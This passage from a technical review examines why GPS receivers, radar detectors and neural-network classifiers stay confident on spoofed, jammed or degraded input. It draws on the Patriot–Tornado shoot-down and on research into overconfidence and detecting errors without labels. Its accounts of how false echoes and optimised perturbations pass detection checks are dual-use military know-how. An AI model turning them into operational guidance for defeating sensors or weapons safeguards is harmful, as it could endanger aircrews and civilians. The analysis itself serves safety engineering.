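Spoofing is now a routine problem for airlines. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), which relays an Aviation Week article, reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency counted about 6,000 incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach. It also quotes an estimate that the real number is 50 times higher. That estimate is hard to check, but reports are bound to undercount spoofing because crews can't report spoofing they don't notice.

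BB.LV's *Aircraft Leap of a Thousand Miles* (2026), drawing on data provided to the BBC, describes navigation systems that suddenly place an aircraft hundreds or even thousands of kilometres from its route. Pilots also hear "Terrain ahead, pull up!" when there is no terrain ahead. The warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground. It relies on satellite navigation for that position, according to a risk assessment by IATA, the airlines' trade association. If the false position is next to a mountain, the alarm can sound at a safe altitude.

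The system may also give no warning of a real mountain if the false position is over flat land. Coen George, vice-president of the Dutch airline pilots' association, called the absence of warnings "equally dangerous" in The Irish Times' *You can no longer fully trust your onboard systems* (2025). Slides from a September 2026 workshop of ICAO (2026), the UN's civil aviation agency, instead rank pilots' steep climbs after false warnings, made without coordinating with air traffic control, as the most severe threat.

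These incidents are weaker evidence for undetectable deception than the yacht trial. An airliner can't move a thousand kilometres in a few seconds, so even a crude innovation gate would reject the jump. Errors this large suggest that some equipment lacks such a check or doesn't act on it. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* quotes advice to compare GPS with ground beacons and with inertial navigation, which tracks the aircraft's own motion. This works only if the second source is independent of GPS. RNT Foundation's *"PULL UP, PULL UP!" yet again* reports that OpsGroup, a group of pilots and operators, listed the inertial reference system among the aircraft systems that spoofing had affected, and found that several systems can be corrupted at once, sometimes with no alert to the crew.

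### False echoes and broken noise models in radar

A radar tracker can follow a false echo for much the same reason that a receiver can accept a false position. *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (Calatrava, Tang and Closas, 2025) models real and false echoes in the same way, as copies of the radar's pulse with some strength, delay, frequency shift and phase. The tracker calculates range from the delay and speed from the frequency shift, so a false echo also gives it a range and a speed.

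The usual quality checks then confirm the wrong answer. In the earlier CFAR example, with 16 reference cells, the threshold was about 11 dB above the average background, so an echo at 20 dB passes easily whether or not an aircraft produced it. A false echo doesn't need to be stronger than the real one, as long as it passes the threshold. If the false target also moves plausibly, it passes the innovation gate, and the tracker reports a good track with a high SNR.

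Calatrava and colleagues review several defences for radar: varying the pulses to make them harder to copy, testing for traces that digital copying leaves in the signal, and using networks of receivers to view the scene from several places. Each adds information or an assumption that the ordinary detection test lacks, so a radar without them has no basis for rejecting a good copy.

CFAR can also fail with no adversary present. Its constant false-alarm rate depends on the reference cells having the same average power as the tested cell. Echoes from rain, waves or the ground, known as clutter, often break this assumption. If the power in each cell is still exponential but the averages differ, the false-alarm probability becomes

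$$P_{FA} = \prod_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{N}\,\frac{\mu_i}{\mu_0}\right)^{-1}$$

where $\mu_0$ is the average power in the tested cell and $\mu_i$ the average in reference cell $i$. Suppose the tested cell lies just inside a rain shower whose echoes are 20 dB stronger than the noise outside. Eight of the 16 reference cells are in the rain and eight are in clear air. With the earlier setting of $\alpha = 12.45$, the false-alarm probability rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0094, or 94 times the design value.

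Just outside the shower, the radar can make the opposite error and miss an aircraft, because the eight rainy cells raise the threshold to about 50 times the level that clear air requires. The display would show an empty cell whether the radar had missed an aircraft or none was there.

The shape of the distribution also matters. Echoes from a rough sea can be spiky, with occasional values far above the average, and engineers often describe such clutter with a Weibull distribution. In one strongly spiky version, the chance that a cell exceeds $t$ times the average power is $e^{-\sqrt{2t}}$, compared with $e^{-t}$ for ordinary noise. A threshold of 9.21 times the average would give one false alarm in 10,000 cells of ordinary noise, but it gives about 137 in this clutter, even if the detector's estimate of the average is exact. The number of false alarms may alert an operator, but the detector's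 output doesn't mark any single one as doubtful.

### The Patriot and the Tornado

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot surface-to-air missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. The Patriot system's computer had classified the aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

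The computer had no learned component. It identified hostile missiles using programmed criteria, such as their flight profile and the lack of a reply to identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system in which an aircraft answers a query with a coded reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met them when it began its descent.

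The aircraft also failed to reply to the IFF query, most likely because its IFF equipment had lost power. Some failures of this kind did not trigger a cockpit warning, and the crew could use the procedure for aircraft without working IFF only if they knew about the fault. The classification criteria counted the missing reply as evidence of an enemy missile, though a broken transponder could also explain it. The IFF fault thus contributed to a misclassification that also raised no alarm.

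The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them and had about a minute to decide. They were trained to react quickly and trust the system. Their communications equipment was still in transit, so they lacked a wider picture of the airspace, and they had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The US investigation found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

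The public summary doesn't mention a confidence score. The label was confident in the practical sense that the system presented it as definite and the crew acted on it.

The mix of traffic made such errors more likely to matter. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, compared with some 41,000 coalition sorties. If a classifier mislabeled only one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and almost a third of its missile labels would be wrong.

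Later in the war, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This case is closer to jamming. According to Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, the system's conventional software reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, a false track that he attributes to electromagnetic interference with the radar. An officer ordered the launchers made ready without intending to fire, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order led to a launch. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shoot-downs for the Army, believes the interceptor's seeker searched for the missile and found the aircraft instead.

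### The difference that remains

Conventional alarms are strong against noise and loss of signal, but weak against false data that fit their assumptions. Deliberate deception can fool neural networks too, but engineers can find the blind spots of conventional equipment by calculation. Before building a receiver, they can use the equation $\mathbf{e} = H\,\Delta\mathbf{x}$ to work out which errors RAIM can't detect. The 94-fold increase in false alarms at the edge of a rain shower also comes from a calculation rather than test flights. A network learns millions of weights from examples, with no specification of which inputs it can handle. Its designers mostly have to find its blind spots by testing, and they can miss the ones they didn't think to test for.

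Written assumptions help only if someone compares them with the conditions in which the weapon will operate. The Tornado was following the published speed and height procedures for returning to its base. The Patriot's criteria were also written down, and the board concluded they should have been much tighter, based on the known threat from Iraq. Comparing the two documents before the war could have revealed that a friendly aircraft returning to base with a broken transponder would match the description of a missile.

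## Why can a neural network be confident about a corrupted input?

A standard classifier has no description of healthy data to compare its input with. Training adjusts its weights to give the correct class a high probability on the training examples, but does not specify what the network should output for a jammed frame. Several mechanisms can make that output confident, and the evidence for them ranges from a mathematical proof to inference from how the equipment works.

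### No place for "none of these"

A softmax divides all the probability among the known classes, so it has no output for "none of these". The network must therefore choose a known class even when the input is corrupted, but its confidence in that class can be low. The minimum is 33% for a three-class network and 10% for a ten-class network, and in principle either network could output its minimum on every jammed frame.

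Training on the usual labels raises a network's confidence. Each label assigns 100% to one class and 0% to the others, and the training loss for an example is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the labelled class. The loss is 0.062 at 94%, 0.001 at 99.9%, and zero only at 100%. Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Distillation for Robust Modulation Classification*, criticise such labels for neural networks that identify a radio signal's modulation, the way a transmitter encodes data in a radio wave. The labels assign 100% to one modulation even when the signal is so noisy that another modulation could easily have produced it.

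Training labels that name a single modulation don't always make a network overconfident on noisy signals. If noise makes two modulations look the same and each accounts for half of such examples, a network that treats the examples alike gets the lowest average loss by assigning 50% to each. The labels do harm when the network is large enough to memorise noisy examples, because it can then reach nearly full confidence on each one. Maroto and colleagues replaced the labels with probabilities calculated from the known noise level, and accuracy on the simplest channel rose slightly, from 85.9% to 86.6%. They did not report confidence, so the labels are only a plausible cause of confident errors under jamming.

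A designer can train a network with an option to abstain. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained a network to predict the reward for assigning an image to each of ten classes or for abstaining. A correct class earned 1 point, a wrong class lost 4 and abstaining scored 0. A blind guess averages $0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 4 = -3.5$ points, so abstaining is better when the image is useless. The network abstained more often as the researchers added noise. A standard classifier trained on the same images never abstained, because abstaining was never the right answer in its training.

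### High confidence far from the training data

Many neural networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such networks become almost certain of some class if the input is large enough.

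Their theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, average or max pooling, and a final layer without a ReLU. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its scores are an affine function of the input, meaning a linear function plus a constant:

$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

The matrix $V$ has one row per class, and both $V$ and $a$ differ between regions. The theorem's one further condition is that no region's matrix has two identical rows. Hein and colleagues consider this very weak, since it is hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it. Then for almost every input $x$ there is a class $k$ whose softmax probability $p_k$ approaches 100% as the factor $\alpha$ that multiplies the input grows:

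$$p_k(\alpha x) \to 1 \quad \text{as} \quad \alpha \to \infty$$

"Almost every" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of inputs. For any confidence level below 100%, such as 99.9%, the network is at least that confident on some multiple of $x$. The theorem does not determine which class the network predicts or how large the multiple must be.

The proof follows the input outward through the regions:

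1. Each ReLU is either on or off. All inputs with the same on-off pattern form one region, and the region has flat boundaries and is convex, which means that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.
2. As $\alpha$ grows, $\alpha x$ moves along a straight line away from zero. This line cannot leave a convex region and enter it again later. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves.
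3. In this last region, the score of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for that class. The lead of class $k$ over class $r$ is $\alpha\,(v_k - v_r) \cdot x + (a_k - a_r)$. Because no two rows are identical, one class has the largest $v_k \cdot x$ for almost every $x$, and its lead grows in proportion to $\alpha$.
4. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the confidence in the leading class approaches 100%.

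Suppose a two-class network gives an input scores of 1 and −1. Its confidence is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.88. If the constants $a_k$ are zero and the input stays in the same region, multiplying the input by five also multiplies the scores by five, to 5 and −5. The confidence rises to $1/(1+e^{-10})$, or 0.99995, even though the larger input contains no new evidence about the class.

Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to repair calibration, does not prevent this, because a larger input still produces the same confidence. Not all classifiers have this problem. Hein and colleagues also prove that a radial basis function network, whose scores fade to zero with distance from stored examples, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from its training data.

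Ulmer and Cinà (2021), in *Know Your Limits*, proved a similar result for an input in which only one number grows without limit, as might happen if one channel of a sensor failed. Their conditions are somewhat stricter, since the matrix in the last region must have no zero entries and the growing number must affect every class's score differently. They left open whether the result holds for GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that is popular in large networks.

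### Inputs that cannot grow without limit

A camera that records brightness in 8 bits cannot output a value above 255, and a radar's analogue-to-digital converter also has a maximum. Many systems rescale their inputs as well. An input that is far away in the theorem's sense may therefore never reach the network. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, go further and question whether magnified inputs usefully represent unfamiliar data. Magnification is the most obvious way to create an outlier on a two-dimensional plot, but magnifying an image of a handwritten digit only makes its pixels brighter, and the image still shows a digit.

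Given this objection, the theorem can't serve as a proof about cameras. Networks may still be unsafe within the sensor's range, and experiments by Hein and colleagues suggest that they often are. The researchers trained four networks on standard sets of small images, then tested them on noise with every pixel inside the valid range. Half of the noise images were training images with their pixels shuffled, and half had random pixel values. The researchers blurred all of them and stretched the contrast back to the full range. In a harder test, they used an algorithm to change each pixel of a noise image by up to 30% of its range, searching for the changes that most increased the network's confidence.

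| Training images | Average confidence on real test images | On noise | On optimised noise | Noise images accepted by a threshold that accepts 95% of real ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99% | 46% | 100% | 0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 98% | 72% | 100% | 33% |
| Objects, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 95% | 83% | 100% | 82% |
| Objects, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 75% | 61% | 100% | 93% |

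Average confidence was lower on ordinary noise than on real images in all four cases, but the last column matters more for an abort rule. The digit network's confidence separated noise from digits almost perfectly, while the CIFAR-10 network's confidence passed the threshold on most noise images. The optimised noise still did not look like anything in the training sets, but every network's average confidence on it rounded to 100%.

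A further experiment relates the theorem to images with a limited pixel range. The researchers multiplied random images by increasing factors until the confidence reached 99.9%, then clipped every pixel to the valid range. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still got more than 95% confidence. In the house-number test, the median factor was 28.1, which pushes about 96% of random pixel values past the upper limit and leaves an almost all-white image with a few darker specks. An overexposed camera might record roughly the same thing, although the experiment involved no camera or laser.

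The networks were small by today's standards and their images were at most 32 pixels wide, so the percentages don't apply to a modern weapon. But the results show that limiting the input range is not enough to prevent confident errors.

### What input normalisation removes

A transmitter 1 kilometre away arrives with about 100 times the power of an identical one at 10 kilometres. A designer who wants the network to identify both can divide each block of $N$ samples by its own root-mean-square level:

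$$\tilde{x}_n = \frac{x_n}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N} |x_m|^2}}$$

Multiplying all the samples by $\alpha$ now changes nothing, because $\alpha$ cancels from the numerator and denominator. Scaling the entire input therefore can't raise the network's confidence as it does in the theorem of Hein and colleagues. The division also removes the absolute level, which a conventional receiver can use to detect jamming.

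Suppose a radio channel contains only the receiver's own noise, with a power of 1 unit, and a noise jammer then raises the power to 100. A conventional monitor that compares the power with a quiet receiver's would register a 20 dB increase. Normalisation scales the samples from before and after jamming to the same power of 1. If both sets consist of independent Gaussian samples, their normalised values follow the same distribution, so no network given only those values can tell an empty channel from a jammed one.

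When a signal is present, some information survives normalisation, because normalisation preserves the ratio of signal to noise. If the signal has a power of 100 and the noise 1, the signal makes up 99% of the total. If a jammer adds another 99 units of noise, the signal's share falls to 50%. The normalised samples look noisier, and a network can learn to lower its confidence accordingly.

Shi, Peng and Zhuang (2022), in *An Improved Automatic Modulation Classification Scheme Based on Adaptive Fusion Network*, found that their network was, on average, more confident about signals with a higher SNR. They trained it to distinguish 11 modulations in simulated signals with SNRs from −20 to 18 dB, and calculated its confidence from how concentrated the three largest probabilities were. But the network had trained on noise across this whole range, so the result doesn't show how it would react to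 a new kind of interference. They also don't report whether they normalised the power of the samples.

It follows from the algebra that normalisation discards the level. This plausibly makes networks more confident under jamming, but confirming it would require an ablation that compares two otherwise identical networks, only one of which receives the level as an additional input. In the meantime, a designer can keep the divisor from the formula and pass it to the decision logic separately.

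### Feature collapse

The earlier layers of a classifier turn the input into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer computes the class scores from them. Training favors features that separate the classes and does little to preserve other information about the input. Very different inputs can therefore end up with the same features. This is called feature collapse when an unfamiliar input ends up with the same features as a familiar one.

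Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, with trucks in the training set near (−1, 0) and launchers near (1, 0). The first number is enough to separate them, so the network may use it as its only feature. If it does, a corrupted input at (1, 50) has the same feature value as a typical launcher and gets the same confidence. Any check that examines only this feature will also miss the corruption.

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a real network on a similar two-dimensional problem. The training data formed two clusters, and the network was also given a grid of unrelated points. Without constraints, the network mapped the whole plane almost onto a single line, and it mapped one point from an empty part of the plane to the same place as the training data.

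They then tested image networks whose last stage should become less certain as the features move away from those of the training data. They measured this with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One unconstrained model classified 93.6% of familiar images correctly but had an AUROC of only 0.498. The same method scored 0.959 with a constraint that forces features to change when the input does. This comparison overstates the constraint's effect, because the constrained model also used a different network architecture. A second method improved less, from 0.876 to 0.958.

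Pearce and colleagues estimated how much feature overlap contributes to the problem in ordinary classifiers. They trained networks on each of five image sets and used the other four as unfamiliar data. A softmax-based uncertainty score had an average AUROC of 88.4%, and a score based on how common an input's features were in training averaged 92.6%. They attributed the gap of 4.2 percentage points to the softmax, mostly to its high confidence in regions beyond the training data, and the remaining 7.4 points below a perfect 100% to feature overlap. The 7.4-point figure may be too high, since it also includes any inaccuracy in their model of which features are common. The loss attributed to overlap was only 0.5 points for the digit network but 17.5 for the one with 100 object classes.

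In neural collapse, long training shrinks the features of each class almost to a single point. Researchers disagree about whether this helps or harms the detection of unfamiliar inputs. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that neural collapse makes networks blind to simple geometric structures, and *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that forcing classes into tighter clusters made detection worse, but others have built successful detectors on the same geometry. Accounts of earlier work also conflict. *Don't Collapse Your Features* cites a 2022 study by Haas and colleagues as evidence that inducing neural collapse early improves detection, while *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites what appears to be the same study as evidence that features close to neural collapse harm it.

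*Beyond the Class Subspace* argues that training on a single domain makes the loss of features especially severe, which is the claim in this literature most relevant to weapons. For example, a network trained only on radar images of vehicles never needs a feature that separates radar images from other kinds of input, so it may not learn one. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) notes that theoretical work on this case is still scarce.

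Feature collapse is well established by experiment, but the experiments used unrelated images rather than jammed ones. A jammer might also benefit from it, because designers often add noise to training images so that the network gives the same answer with or without the noise. If this works perfectly, the noise leaves no trace in the features and so doesn't change the confidence. This is an inference from the mechanism, not a measured effect.

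### Trackers that always return a position

A neural tracker that picks the highest-scoring position in its search window always returns a position, even if the target has gone. Correlation filters have the same weakness. MOSSE, one such filter, uses the peak-to-sidelobe ratio to detect this case, and a learned tracker needs an equivalent check.

A softmax across positions may look like such a test. Suppose the window has 1,000 positions. A truck in view scores 12 and every other position scores 0, which gives the truck's position a probability of 99.4%. Then the truck drives behind a building:

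- If only fog and blurred ground remain, the best match might score 4 and the rest 0. The probability falls to about 5%, and a threshold can catch the loss.
- If a bus is parked nearby, it might score 10. The tracker then reports the position of the bus with a probability of about 96%.

The softmax compares the best match only with the other candidates in the window, so a high probability doesn't establish that the match is the original target. The probabilities also stay the same if all the scores fall by the same amount. Keeping the best match's raw score helps detect such a fall, but another object, such as a bus, may still score well enough to pass.

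Designers can add a target-absence score to a tracker so that it can output "no answer". The score is a separate output trained on frames with and without the target. It is also learned, so training it on targets hidden behind buildings may not make it reliable when a laser is pointed at the camera. How often such scores would fail under jamming has to be tested, and can't be inferred just from the fact that a tracker without one always gives an answer.

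### Why plain noise often lowers confidence

Networks are not confident about every corrupted input, even though high confidence can arise in many ways. Pearce and colleagues report that softmax confidence alone typically separates familiar images from unrelated ones with an AUROC between 75% and 99%, well above chance.

Their explanation is that a trained network acts as a filter. Each convolutional layer compares small patches of its input with learned patterns and produces a large output where they match. Noise rarely contains the patterns that distinguish the training classes, so the features it produces tend to be small or to occur in unusual combinations. Small features bring the scores closer together. In the earlier example, scores of 5, 2 and 1 gave "launcher" a confidence of 94%. If noise shrinks all three scores to a fifth, they become 1, 0.4 and 0.2, and the confidence falls to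 50%.

Pearce and colleagues tested the filter idea on black-and-white digit images measuring 9 by 9 pixels. They generated more than 100 million random images and looked at the ones the network assigned to each digit with the highest confidence. All of these contained shapes resembling that digit.

Kang and colleagues observed a similar pattern across eight datasets. As test data became less like the training data, the networks' outputs generally moved closer to the constant output that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier, this output is the share of each class in the training set. To find the cause, they rotated or added noise to images of digits and objects and measured what happened inside the networks. The features of the altered images aligned less well with the main directions of the weights, so the signal shrank from layer to layer.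 The output then came mostly from the biases, which are constants that each layer adds regardless of the input, and the biases alone produced roughly the class shares.

This tendency helps an abort rule only if the classes are about equally common in the training data. With ten equally common classes, confidence drifts towards 10%. If 90% of the training images showed empty ground, it would drift towards 90% for "empty ground". A weapon that looks for launchers would then hold its fire, which is probably the less harmful error. But a weapon that checks an area for civilians before firing could fire in response to the same output.

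The results of Kang and colleagues and of Hein and colleagues are compatible, since confidence was also lower on noise than on real images in the table above. But they have different implications for a confidence threshold. Average confidence can be lower on noise while most noise images still score above the threshold, as with the CIFAR-10 network. Kang and colleagues also write that they cannot yet fully characterise when a network will revert to the constant answer, and that it did not do so for adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered to mislead the network.

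### Why structured interference may be harder

The filter explanation suggests that a network could stay confident when interference contains edges, stripes or repeated pulses, because these can match learned patterns by accident or design. The features computed from such interference don't have to shrink, so the network may not drift towards a cautious answer.

The clearest evidence comes from Hein and colleagues, who optimised noise by changing each pixel by at most 30% and raised the digit network's average confidence from 46% to 100%. In radio, Maroto and colleagues reduced their standard network's accuracy from 86% to 20% using an optimised disturbance with about a hundredth of the signal's power, but they did not report the network's confidence in its wrong answers.

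Both attacks are easier on a computer than on a battlefield. The researchers calculated each disturbance from the network's own weights and the exact input, then added it directly to the data. A jammer would usually have neither, and its transmission would change on the way to the receiver. The attacks therefore show that a network can confidently misclassify inputs close to ordinary noise and signals, but not that a real jammer would find those inputs.

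Interference can have structure without being optimised. Hein and colleagues blurred their ordinary noise to give it coarse patterns, and the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on it was 83%, higher than its 80% on photographs of house numbers. Their published comparison doesn't include the same noise without the blur, so the blur is only a possible explanation for the high confidence.

Deceptive jamming may be even harder to detect, because a false echo that copies a real target well contains the features that the network learned from real targets. These features are neither small nor unusual, so the filter explanation gives no reason to expect lower confidence.

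## What do measurements show about confidence under degraded input?

The mechanisms have opposing effects on confidence, so researchers can find out what happens with a given sensor only by comparing confidence with accuracy on the same degraded data. Few researchers have made this comparison for the sensors that weapons use, and most of them studied natural degradation.

### Radar detectors in a changing sea

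*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a radar network's confidence indicates how often it is wrong when the sea changes. The data are 71 groups of echoes from a radar at Yantai, on the Chinese coast, which recorded for 65.5 seconds about once an hour over three days in November 2022. Conditions ranged from small waves to rough seas. The targets were two steel buoys, passing cargo ships and a simulated target whose echoes were added to the recordings. Nobody jammed the radar, so the only distribution shift came from the sea clutter.

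The researchers picked eight groups, two from each of four sea states, and trained a separate detector on part of each group. All eight detectors were ResNets, a common design in which some connections skip layers. The researchers then ran each detector on the 70 groups it had not trained on, for a total of 560 tests. In the two-class version, the detector classifies a range cell as containing a target or only clutter. In the five-class version, it also classifies the target as one of four kinds.

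In use, nobody has the true labels, so an operator can't count the errors. The simplest substitute is to estimate the error rate from average confidence. With $n$ answers and confidences $\hat{p}_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat{E}_{\text{AC}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 - \hat{p}_i\right)$$

An average confidence of 97% gives an estimated error rate of 3%, which is correct if the network is calibrated. With two classes, confidence can't fall below 50%, so the estimate can't exceed 50% however bad the detector becomes.

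Zang and colleagues scored such estimates with the balanced mean absolute error (BMAE). They sorted the tests into $B$ intervals by true error rate, averaged the size of the misses within each interval, and then averaged the intervals with equal weight:

$$\text{BMAE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}_b|}\sum_{m \in \mathcal{B}_b}\bigl|\hat{E}_m - E_m\bigr|$$

Here $\mathcal{B}_b$ is the set of tests in interval $b$, $E_m$ is the true error rate in test $m$, and $\hat{E}_m$ is the estimate. Suppose 90 tests have low error rates and estimates that miss by 1 percentage point, while 10 tests have high error rates and estimates that miss by 50. The ordinary average miss is 5.9 points, and the balanced average is 25.5. The balanced average keeps a few large misses from being obscured by many easy tests, but it isn't the typical miss across all 560 tests, and a high-error interval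 may contain few tests.

The table gives the BMAE in percentage points for four of the methods they compared.

| Number of classes | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence | Optimal transport | Thresholded optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.17 | 27.09 | 3.76 | 2.17 |
| 3 | 35.81 | 29.48 | 4.67 | 2.86 |
| 4 | 36.96 | 30.42 | 7.94 | 4.77 |
| 5 | 38.28 | 31.82 | 9.51 | 6.20 |

The error rates estimated from confidence were mostly too low, and they were further off when the true error rate was higher. Average confidence was therefore least informative about the detectors that had degraded most.

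Zang and colleagues don't report the confidence of wrong answers separately, and it can't be worked out from the gap between the true error rate and the rate implied by average confidence. Suppose half the answers are wrong and average confidence is 82%, which implies an error rate of 18%, or 32 points too low. Even if every correct answer had 100% confidence, the wrong ones would average 64%. If correct and wrong answers had the same average confidence, it would be 82%. Rejecting answers below 80% confidence might stop most of the errors in the first case and few in the second.

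The thresholded version allows a firmer conclusion. It sets a confidence threshold on familiar data so that the share of answers below the threshold matches the known error rate. The share below the same threshold on new data is then the estimated error rate. If this estimate is 27 points too low, at least 27% of all answers must be both wrong and above the threshold. An abort rule with the same threshold would accept all of these wrong answers. A stricter threshold might catch more of them but also cause more aborts on correct answers.

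### How the optimal-transport estimate works

The average-confidence method estimates a network's error rate using only the probabilities the network assigns to its own answers. If the network wrongly labels nearly everything as clutter with 98% confidence, the estimated error rate is 2%. Zang and colleagues developed an estimator, probabilistic optimal transport (POT), that also uses the mix of classes in the training data and assumes that the deployment data contain the same mix.

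The calculation has three steps:

1. Take one label for each of the network's outputs, with the classes in the training proportions. These labels don't belong to particular echoes.
2. Calculate what it would cost to pair each output with each label. If the network gave class $k$ a probability of $p_k$, pairing that output with label $k$ costs $1 - p_k$.
3. Find the pairing with the lowest total cost. The average cost per output is the estimated error rate.

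Suppose half of the training cells contained a target. The network now examines ten cells and calls nine of them clutter and one a target, each with 98% confidence. The pairing has to use five target labels. One fits the cell that the network called a target, at a cost of 0.02, but the other four must go to cells it called clutter, at 0.98 each. The five clutter labels cost 0.02 each. The average is

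$$\frac{6 \times 0.02 + 4 \times 0.98}{10} = 0.404$$

If the ten cells contain five targets, the network has missed four of them, and its true error rate is 40%, close to the estimate.

The thresholded version (TPOT) counts the costs at or above a threshold instead of averaging all costs, so a few unusually large ones can't distort the result. Zang and colleagues chose the threshold on validation data with a known error rate, so that the share of costs at or above it matched that rate as closely as possible. With a threshold of 0.5, TPOT would count four of the ten cells in the example and estimate an error rate of 40%.

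In the same example, if the ten cells contain only one target, the network has made no mistakes, but POT still estimates a 40% error rate because the training mix no longer applies. POT can also miss errors. If there are five targets and the network calls every target clutter and every clutter cell a target, all ten answers are wrong, but POT estimates only 2% because their proportions match the training mix. Zang and colleagues acknowledge this second weakness and write that their analysis doesn't establish that the error rate can always be identified from unlabelled data.

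They also prove that POT's error estimate is never lower than the one from average confidence. If the assumption about the mix holds, POT's estimate is also never lower than half the distance between the predicted mix and the true one. In the example, the network calls 10% of cells targets when 50% are, a distance of 0.4, so POT's estimate must be at least 20%. They don't claim the same guarantee for TPOT. Average confidence was too optimistic in the tests, but these results don't prove that it always is. For example, a network that is right every time at 70% confidence gets an estimated error rate of 30%.

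The tests suited the method's assumption because the same radar watched the same two buoys for three days, so the mix of classes probably changed little from one group to the next. The published comparisons don't include a deliberate change in the mix. A weapon is less likely to meet the mix it trained on. Launchers might appear in half of its training images but be almost entirely absent from the ground it flies over, and the enemy decides how many are there. Designers could replace the training mix with an estimate for the mission area, but a wrong estimate would cause the same error.

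The method also estimates the error rate of a batch of answers without identifying the wrong ones. Zang and colleagues intend it to trigger updates to a detector. A drone that surveys an area for several minutes could perhaps use it to switch off automatic engagement. It would help less in the last seconds of an attack, when the decision depends on a single answer.

### Radar recognition with jamming in the training data

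Each sea-clutter detector was trained on a single recording. *JointHRRP-Net* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead studies a network exposed to jamming throughout its training. The network identifies aircraft from a high-resolution range profile, a one-dimensional plot of echo strength along the radar's line of sight. Strongly reflecting parts of the aircraft and false echoes from a jammer both appear as peaks.

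The researchers started with clean profiles of 12 simulated aircraft types and added computer-generated noise and jamming. They used four kinds of jamming, all based on the radar's own waveform. For example, one chops the intercepted pulse into pieces and rearranges them, and another samples the pulse intermittently and retransmits the slices with delays. Each profile contained one to four kinds of jamming. The network first separates the mixture into a part dominated by the target and a part dominated by the jamming, then classifies each.

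The network's average recall across the test set was 94%, compared with 86% for the best competing network. In the hardest condition, the signal-to-noise ratio and the signal-to-jamming ratio (SJR) were both −10 dB, so the noise and the jamming each had ten times the energy of the target's echo. The network still identified about 76% of the aircraft, compared with about 8% for random guessing among the 12 types. On measured profiles of three aircraft types with simulated jamming added, average recall was 96%.

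Learned perception can thus remain fairly accurate under strong jamming if its training included that jamming. Such training doesn't guarantee accuracy, however. Zhao and colleagues retrained every competing network on the same jammed data, and one of them, a transformer, reached an average recall of only 48%. The tests also used the same four kinds of jamming as the training, and −10 dB was the edge of the training range for both ratios, so the results don't show how well the networks would perform under other kinds of jamming or a stronger jammer.

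The important measurement for an abort rule is how confident the network was in the 24% of answers it got wrong in the hardest condition. Zhao and colleagues report accuracy, precision and recall, but not calibration or how confidence changes with noise or jamming.

Their closest result comes from training the network on nine aircraft types, holding out three others, and adding a step to reject unknown aircraft. Under jamming, the system separated known from unknown aircraft with an AUROC of 90.5% and accepted 99.75% of the known ones. They don't report the share of unknown aircraft it accepted at that setting. The result concerns unfamiliar aircraft, so it doesn't show whether confidence can be used to detect errors on familiar aircraft obscured by jamming.

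The network also outputs the combination of jamming types present, which decision logic could use. In the hardest condition, this output was exactly right for about 92% of profiles. A designer might turn it into a jamming flag, but the test doesn't show how often such a flag would raise a false alarm, because every training profile contained at least one kind of jamming and the network never had to classify a clean one.

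### Confidence and noise in radio classifiers

Networks that identify a radio signal's modulation provide the most direct evidence on noise, because researchers usually test them over a wide range of SNRs. Their accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as SNR rises. In *Automatic Modulation Classification with Deep Neural Networks* (2023), accuracy was close to chance below −12 dB and reached 99% at about 12 dB and above.

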